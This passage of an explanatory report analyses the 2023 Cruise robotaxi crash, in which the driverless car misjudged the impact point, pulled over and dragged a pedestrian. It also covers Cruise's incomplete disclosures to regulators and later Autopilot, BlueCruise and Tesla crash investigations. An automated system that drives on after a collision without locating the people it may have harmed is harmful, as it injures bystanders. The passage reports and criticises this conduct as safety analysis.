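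The fullest account of this crash comes from two firms that Cruise hired, because the NTSB has not investigated it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for paid robotaxi rides (Cruise, 2024).

Both reports have limits. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people who had worked for Cruise, but no regulators. Exponent relied on Cruise for its data, and much of the public version of its report is blacked out. Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Neither firm assessed Cruise's overall approach to safety. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines their timelines and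 draws the safety lessons the reports left out.

### Two impacts

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan Sentra. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

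| Time (seconds) | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | About 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet short of where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
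| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | It detects a problem with a wheel and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest |

The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds before she fell into the next lane. Its driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault. The robotaxi was about 7 feet from her when its software commanded the brakes, so it slowed by only half a mile per hour before the impact.

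### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly by estimating its severity. After a severe collision, the car made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a milder one, it could make an "outermost lane stop", pulling over out of traffic.

The software estimated severity from what the car had hit and where on the car the impact had occurred. It treated anything other than a large object or motor vehicle as a person, so it could respond cautiously without recognising a pedestrian. In this respect Cruise's design was better than Uber's, in which a wrong label could ruin the prediction. Exponent found that the car's trouble classifying the pedestrian did not affect its decision to move. The car moved because it got her position wrong.

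The robotaxi had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute before it hit her. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the tracking became intermittent. The software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and it braked because it had detected something in the space ahead. By then she was so close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The collision software used the most recent tracking data, which placed her beside the robotaxi, so it recorded a side impact although the front bumper had hit her.

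The software classified the collision as a side impact, so it chose to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and should not have needed to move. But Cruise's map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It would probably have stayed still if the software had identified the point of impact correctly or if the map had been right.

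Several signs that something was under the car did not change the software's plan:

- The anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel ran over her.
- A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.
- The traction control activated 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's movement.

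The car finally stopped when a check on its own condition detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a stopping place for up to 100 feet, so the check probably spared the pedestrian a much longer dragging, though it was not designed to detect a trapped person.

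The robotaxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Leaving the traffic lane was sensible because a robotaxi stopped there can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis in their way, and Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. The published part of Exponent's report gives no reason for Cruise's choice other than reaching a minimal risk condition.

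The rule accounted for the danger of stopping in a traffic lane but not enough for the danger of moving after a collision. Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and a car can hurt someone while getting to it. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it. If it cannot, it should wait for remote assistance.

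The robotaxi contacted its remote assistance centre but did not wait for an answer. Waiting would have blocked the lane a little longer, a minor problem compared with the risk of dragging someone. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Koopman quotes an answer that Cruise staff prepared before briefing NHTSA, which said it "would not be reasonable to expect" the Nissan to hit the pedestrian and throw her into the robotaxi's lane. Exponent wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable", but it listed the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

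Exponent also calculated that, allowing for the delay before the brakes take effect, the software would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to prevent it. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, so software reacting only to her landing would have had to respond instantly. Cruise's software took about half a second. Koopman accepts that a real system needs some time to react, but argues that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm.

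The robotaxi had earlier warnings, though. At 4.8 seconds before it hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. A moment later she stopped in a lane with a car coming towards her. The software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the robotaxi's path, but when it planned that path it did not consider that they might hit each other. Koopman infers that it had no way to represent what such a collision would do to them. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second, then gently accelerated.

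By Exponent's figures, a braking command within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian would have stopped the robotaxi in time. This assumes she would have landed in the same place, which seems reasonable because the robotaxi did not affect how the Nissan threw her.

Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It estimated that a driver would take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But adding the two times overstates how hard it was to stop in time, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. If a driver could brake as late as Exponent's calculation allows, anyone who reacted within 2.1 seconds would have stopped short of her. Only the fastest drivers in Exponent's range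 react that quickly, so its conclusion still holds for most people.

A human driver may not be the right comparison, since companies often promote automated vehicles for their all-round sensors and fast reactions. Koopman objects that Exponent applies its standard inconsistently. Exponent's analysis compares the car with a human when a human would have been too slow, but elsewhere accepts weaknesses that a human driver would not have, such as losing track of someone who has just been hit a few feet away.

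Koopman also criticises what the robotaxi did before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, it sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed, and Koopman thinks this probably applied even though she was crossing against the signal. A slower robotaxi would have had more time to react and would have hit her less hard.

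The robotaxi could have avoided the impact without predicting a collision, by slowing down when the Nissan hit the pedestrian in view of its cameras 2.9 seconds earlier. Slowing down whenever someone nearby has just been hit would cause few false alarms, because it happens so rarely. After a meeting in which state officials asked about this kind of anticipation, two Cruise employees agreed that the officials' scenario was an "insane hypothetical". They had a point about prediction, because a car that braked whenever two other road users might collide would brake constantly.

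### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the robotaxi within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. According to notes from an internal review, one saw her flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise did not interview them until October 10 at the earliest. Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after mass layoffs in December. One then declined an interview, and the other did not reply.

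Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander did so about two minutes after the crash.

The information reached managers slowly. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classed it as minor, and did not reclassify it as major until 11:31 p.m. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and noticed skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. The photographs reached the company's database at 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had processed all the car's data, more than four hours later.

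The director of systems integrity worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved, and posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

By then the company was preoccupied with its press coverage. Early reports had blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan, so Cruise had good reason to correct them. But its background statement to reporters said that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The communications staff who drafted the statement just after midnight did not know it was wrong. At the 6:45 meeting, senior leaders considered updating the company's public account but decided against it. Staff kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon, and also showed them a video that ended before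 the dragging.

Around midday, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that Cruise's overall record did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

### The video shown to officials

Cruise briefed four groups of officials on October 3. Each time, staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions.

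| Officials | How the video played | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Connection problems | None |
| NHTSA | Froze and blacked out; at one point the presenter paused it after the impact and did not restart it | None |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | Disputed | None |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Without problems, several times | Officials noticed the movement and asked about it |

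At the DMV meeting, the presenter was using his home internet connection. Most of the Cruise staff there said he had played the full video, with glitches, but the DMV said the footage had ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played, or tried to play, the full version. It also considered the dispute irrelevant, because Cruise never told the DMV in words that its car had dragged someone.

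Cruise had prepared to answer questions about the dragging. At a meeting before the NHTSA briefing, the deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue", according to notes from the meeting. After the DMV briefing, the same lawyer wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian", according to the programmer Luu, whose notes reproduce many of the messages in Quinn Emanuel's report. Nobody contacted the regulators to make sure they knew.

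The meeting with city officials later that afternoon supports Cruise's claim that it was willing to show the dragging. It also shows how noticeable the dragging was when the video played properly, which should have made Cruise wonder why NHTSA and the DMV had not asked about it.

NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, about three hours after its briefing, but the DMV did not get it until October 13. The reporting rules at the time required Cruise to send NHTSA a written report within a day and update it after 10 and 30 days, describing what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal prepared the first two reports, which left out the dragging. The deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft of the first. In early November, after General Motors urged Cruise to be more complete, Cruise filed a third report, in which it stated that the car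 had pulled the pedestrian forward.

### Leadership and intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and wrote that there was "no captain of the ship". More than 200 employees joined the online crisis room, which Vogt and the chief operating officer closed within a day of the crash. Different people attended each briefing, and they did not share what they had learned afterwards. The chief legal officer attended the DMV meeting and, by his own account, left it without knowing about the dragging.

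People at Cruise had the important information, but nobody made sure it affected decisions, as at Uber's test division before the Tempe crash. Luu, who has written about several corporate investigations, thinks Cruise's conduct was normal for a technology company and probably more open than that of most large ones. On this view, Cruise applied the habits of an industry that rarely has to explain its failures to a safety regulator. This may explain its conduct, but Cruise was running cars on public streets under permits that depended on regulators knowing how the cars behaved.

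Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise would be unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA while trying to hide it from the DMV. It attributed the gaps in the written reports to weak oversight and a misunderstanding of the rules.

Federal prosecutors later took a harsher view of the written reports. In November 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to resolve a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written record, so it does not settle what Cruise intended in the meetings. But it is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's explanation that the reports resulted from confusion and poor supervision. The law firm was working for Cruise and had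 warned that it was still reviewing documents.

### Suspension, recall and fines

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. It gave two reasons: the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. The DMV said it had learned of the pullover from another government agency. Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a response to the non-disclosure than to the crash. The order only partly supports this, because the safety concern was a separate reason and might have been enough by itself.

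Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* records that Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere on October 26. Cruise filed a recall on November 2. The recall covered the driving software in 950 vehicles, and the filing estimates that all of them had the defect. Cruise said that its software update would have kept the car stationary after the October 2 impact. The update fixes the response to this kind of collision, but it would not by itself have made the car brake sooner.

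Vogt resigned. Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The fines were small by comparison:

- NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, under a consent order, for not fully reporting the crash (Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024)).
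- The criminal case cost it $500,000. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the deferred prosecution agreement lasts three years. Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold off on a charge as long as the company keeps to the terms.
- The state utilities commission accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and of misleading the public. Fortune (2024) reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000.

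The pedestrian will reportedly receive a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million, several times the two federal penalties combined. Because Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors, losing permission to operate was likely to matter more than any of these sums. California could withdraw that permission within weeks because it required a permit, which Arizona had not done when Uber was testing there.

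In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and concentrate on automation for privately owned cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, not the crash. But the suspension had put on hold Cruise's plans to expand in San Francisco and launch in Los Angeles and other cities.

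## Drivers who stopped watching: Autopilot and BlueCruise, 2021 to 2026

Unlike Cruise's driverless robotaxi, most cars that can steer themselves rely on a driver to watch the road. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants and aircraft, explained why people are badly suited to this kind of monitoring. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people whatever the designers could not automate, including noticing when the machine has failed. She noted that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

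Later experiments found that consistent reliability makes this worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software watched the engines and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers caught far fewer of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did much better when watching the engines was their only task, so their other tasks caused much of the problem. Drivers with a phone or a navigation screen nearly always have something else to do as well.

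Expectations also affect whether people notice hazards. In its 2026 report on two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road footage. When half the clips contained a hazard, people usually spotted it in less than half a second. In a study where only 1% of clips contained one, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A car stopped in the middle of a fast, quiet freeway is much more like the rare hazard.

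The NTSB reviewed several on-road studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road for longer, and used phones and screens more, than when they drove themselves. In one study of cars that required hands on the wheel, drivers triggered the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Newer systems that could steer for longer without interruption led to more of this behaviour than older systems from the same maker. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, surveyed owners of cars from three manufacturers. The owners said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and thought it was safer to do them then. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

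IIHS found no reduction in crash rates when it compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. A large reduction might have justified some loss of attention, but the result suggests that partial automation is mainly a convenience. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

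NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier incidents. The investigation covered about two million cars and closed on April 25, 2024. By then the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The table combines figures from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
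|---|---|---|
| **Analysed for the defect finding** | **467** | **13** |
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer but left cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
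| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

In the steering crashes, the driver had apparently turned off Autopilot's steering without realising it. A firm enough pull on the wheel cancels the steering but leaves the cruise control on, so the car keeps its speed and drifts out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's input.

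All 13 fatal crashes were frontal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

- ten seconds or more in 19 crashes;
- five to ten seconds in 40;
- two to five seconds in 42;
- less than two seconds in eight.

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds to respond, in which a car going 65 mph travels about 480 feet. NHTSA also had records of how 135 drivers responded. Of those, 82% braked only in the last second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

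A crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 closely resembles the fatal Florida crashes of 2016 and 2019. A Tesla traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a truck turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

These figures come only from crashes, so they cannot show how often Autopilot drivers look up in time. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla's cars mostly send automatic reports only for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in just 18% of police-recorded crashes. But the visibility times do rule out the most obvious defence of the system, that the hazards appeared too suddenly for anyone to react.

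NHTSA also noted that the drivers crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's monitoring criteria for an engaged driver. The driver in the 2016 Williston crash had met Tesla's criteria too.

### The critical safety gap and the recall

NHTSA's explanation was that Autopilot was easy to turn on and did enough of the driving to invite confidence, but only weakly checked whether drivers were paying attention. According to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2024), this mismatch left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to handle and what it could handle, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

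NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand in the other cars it tested, lane centring paused and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched its steering off, which gave drivers a reason not to steer. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests the driver is not in control, while other companies used words like "assist".

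In 2017, NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation after finding that the systems had performed as designed. In 2024, it instead asked whether the design suited the way people would predictably use it.

On December 12, 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every car with any version of Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was meant to make the warnings more effective and to reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA was not sure this would be enough, so on the day it closed the investigation it opened a recall query to assess the remedy. The agency aims to finish such queries within eight months, but that deadline passed in December 2024 without a published result.

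### Two BlueCruise crashes in eight days

Ford's BlueCruise had two safeguards of the kind the NTSB had wanted from Tesla. Its hands-free mode worked only on mapped, limited-access highways, and a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes. Even so, in early 2024, two 2022 Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode drove into stationary cars, killing three people.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
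|---|---|---|
| Date and time | February 24, 2024, 9:48 p.m. | March 3, 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a disabled Toyota in the left lane |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both stopped cars |
| Last alert to the Ford driver | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |

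Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. In both cases, a driver ahead of the Ford had just avoided the same obstacle. One changed lanes quickly, and the other, in Philadelphia, swerved around the stopped cars, then lost control and hit the barriers.

Ford gave investigators two reasons why its cars had not braked. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid false alarms, which is also why Uber held back braking in Tempe. Automatic emergency braking does cover stationary vehicles at any speed, but only if the radar and camera together indicate with high confidence that the hazard is real. Ford said it would not expect current emergency braking systems to reach that confidence at highway speed in the dark, and it considered its approach to false alarms consistent with the rest of the industry.

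The records from Philadelphia fit this explanation. The car's combined radar and camera data first showed a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 49 feet. The system gave this detection a confidence score of zero, and emergency braking required a five. The NTSB accepted that both crashes were probably beyond the technology's capabilities, because the leading safety tests for stopped vehicles had not gone above about 50 mph.

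Ford's account is credible, but it makes the overall design harder to defend. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, 15 mph above the speed at which its cruise control stopped responding to stationary cars. The owner's manual did not mention this cut-off. Above it, the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car was a driver watching the road, so safety depended heavily on how well Ford's camera could tell whether the driver was watching.

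### What the camera counted as attention

Ford's system classed drivers as distracted if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds straight. Any look ahead of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without getting an alert. That driver would spend about 96% of the time not watching the road. At the speed of the San Antonio car, they would travel nearly 550 feet each time they looked away.

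The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. He spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the car's central screen. He looked at it three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and looked back at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

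Each of his looks at the screen in those five seconds was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car screens. But he never looked at the road long enough to work out that the Honda wasn't moving. At night, the main clue is that a stopped car seems to grow as it gets nearer, and nobody can judge that well in 0.4 seconds.

He had also received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after looking away for at least five seconds. The second alert did not escalate, so he presumably looked up, when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead on a straight, lit road. Then he went back to the screen. An alert can't make a driver search the road for a hazard he doesn't expect, even if it gets him to look up.

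In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators suspected it was a phone, so they had a volunteer sit in the same position in a matching car and look at a phone held in the same place. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera was low on the steering column, pointing at the driver's face, and the area between the top of the wheel and the windscreen was outside its view.

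This test shows that she could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but it does not prove that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone itself, so they could not check other apps. The NTSB concluded only that phone use was likely.

Euro NCAP has stricter requirements for cars that want its top rating.

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's 2025 protocol |
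|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Alert after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look ahead needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The protocol is newer than the cars, so it would be unfair to use it to judge what Ford should have known in 2022, but it does show what a camera can now do. Under the protocol, the San Antonio driver's two long looks away from the road, which triggered alerts, would have used up the 10-second allowance unless he had looked ahead for two full seconds in between. He would also have been warned earlier, though he might not have heeded the warnings, given what he did after the alerts he got.

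For this reason the NTSB also wants systems that keep drivers involved. One method is shared steering, in which the car holds its lane a little less precisely and the driver keeps making small corrections. Research cited in its report suggests this improves engagement, but only when drivers have their hands on the wheel. BlueCruise accepted small corrections but didn't require them in hands-free mode, and neither driver was making any.

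### Alcohol and speed

The NTSB estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes drivers to be impaired at 0.08. A separate test found the active ingredient of cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. The driver in San Antonio showed no sign of intoxication when police checked him, but the man in the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level of about 0.3, which might be why he had stopped in the middle of a freeway.

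Ford's camera could not detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford had a separate feature for detecting drowsy drivers, but it measured variations in steering, so it was useless when BlueCruise was steering. This is almost exactly Bainbridge's irony, because the automation took over the activity that would have revealed the driver's condition.

Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to avoid. The driver had a clear view of the stopped car for at most about five seconds at 71 mph, and would have had nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. Ford had a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require it, and investigators inferred that it was off. Drivers could also set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so even with it on, the car might have gone through the work zone at 65 mph.

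The technology mattered in the Philadelphia crash, even though the driver was drunk and might well have crashed an ordinary car. BlueCruise let her travel 27 mph over the limit in that condition, probably while using a phone, and its monitoring system recorded her as attentive with high confidence.

In its probable cause statement for San Antonio, the NTSB blamed the driver's distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise, and listed the car's inability to detect the stopped Honda as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, it blamed impairment, distraction and misuse of the system, with the driver's speed and Ford's failure to control it as contributing factors. The NTSB did not mention the flaws in the driver monitoring in either statement, although it discussed them at length in the report and had listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor at Mountain View.

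### What the NTSB asked for

The Board made six new recommendations in March 2026. It asked Ford to build driver monitoring that adds up short looks away, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked the company to limit speeding and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use (drivers could switch the braking off, though neither of these two had). Both requests apply to new vehicles, so they would not change cars like the two Mach-Es, but Tesla's recall covered cars that people already owned.

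The Board asked NHTSA to require the same kind of monitoring in every new car with partial automation. Its other requests to NHTSA concerned data. In its sixth recommendation, it asked the Department of Transportation for general design guidelines, including maximum speeds that suit what a system can detect. The Board also repeated an earlier request for technology that stops drunk people from driving. Congress had ordered a rule on this by November 2024, and NHTSA missed the deadline.

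"We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," said Homendy, the Board's chair, in a news release from the NTSB (2026).

NHTSA has been slow to set a standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB first asked it to develop one with SAE International. In July 2025 NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown no interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write a standard alone. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, so the technology is ready for mass production.

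### Dividing the blame

We can blame the driver without blaming the company less, as with Vasquez and Uber in Tempe. In a civil trial, though, a jury may have to assign each a percentage of the responsibility.

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Florida on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on and had bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

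Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The jury seems to have accepted much of this, since it assigned him about two thirds of the responsibility. But a driver who reaches for a phone because he trusts the car is close to the foreseeable misuse that NHTSA described, and a third is a plausible share for a company that had not closed the gap. The percentage is one jury's judgement about one crash and does not measure how much Autopilot's design contributes to crashes in general.

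In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. They argued that Florida law sets this cap and that excessive punitive damages discourage innovations that benefit society. The argument about innovation is weaker for partial automation than for automatic emergency braking, because there is good evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes.

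A crash in Katy, Texas, shows the opposite risk, that people will blame the software before anyone has checked the data. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that he also said he had passed out.

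The car's data complicated his account. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 system despite its name, had been engaged. But the driver overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The street had a 30 mph speed limit and ended at a junction where the car had to turn right, but the car went straight on.

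Covering Katy reported that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1. The woman's family has sued him and Tesla, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). The NTSB's findings are preliminary and the Board has not yet determined the probable cause, so The Next Web went too far when it summarised them as showing that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. The pedal data are strong evidence that the software did not choose the speed, but they don't show why the driver pressed the pedal. Someone who had lost consciousness might also press it.

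On the present evidence, the Katy crash is therefore a poor example of automation complacency. It still raises the design question of whether a car should accept full acceleration towards a dead end when its software has identified the speed limit as 30 mph. One good reason to let drivers override the software is that they may need to escape a danger it has not detected. Limiting only extreme inputs would preserve most of that freedom, but the software would have to distinguish a mistake from an emergency, which is not easy.

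Tesla was able to publish the main facts about the Katy crash within four days. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. The module that should have recorded BlueCruise's behaviour in San Antonio saved no data. Without Ford's help, the police could not have found out from either car whether BlueCruise was on.

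The difference also distorts the national figures. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes to NHTSA under the rules for partial automation, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers, while Ford reported 35. Some of that gap may come from how the systems perform and how much people use them, but much of it probably comes from Tesla's cars reporting their own crashes. In its two other requests to NHTSA, the NTSB asked for rules requiring new cars with partial automation to record what the system and its driver alerts were doing, and to notify the manufacturer of a serious crash. NHTSA had planned to propose more recording of this kind but dropped the plan in 2025.

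## Conditions the systems failed to recognise, 2024 to 2026

A person who drives into thick fog normally notices it and slows down. Software must likewise detect when conditions exceed what it can handle, then respond safely by slowing down, stopping or getting a human to take over. Restricting a car to mapped roads does not remove this problem, because fog, a stopped school bus or a row of cones can appear on a road that was within the operational design domain (ODD) an hour earlier.

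Since 2024, US agencies have opened several cases about Tesla and Waymo cars that kept driving through conditions like these. Most of the findings are still preliminary, and the account of the construction-zone failures comes from Waymo itself.

| Case | Latest official step | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | NHTSA began an engineering analysis in March 2026 and sent Tesla more questions in July | Whether there is a defect |
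| Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026 | The NTSB published a preliminary report in March 2026 | The probable cause |
| Waymo's software remedy for school buses | NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 | Whether the remedy was adequate |
| Waymo cars in freeway construction zones | Waymo filed a recall in June 2026 and amended it in July | Whether the remedy works |

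### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

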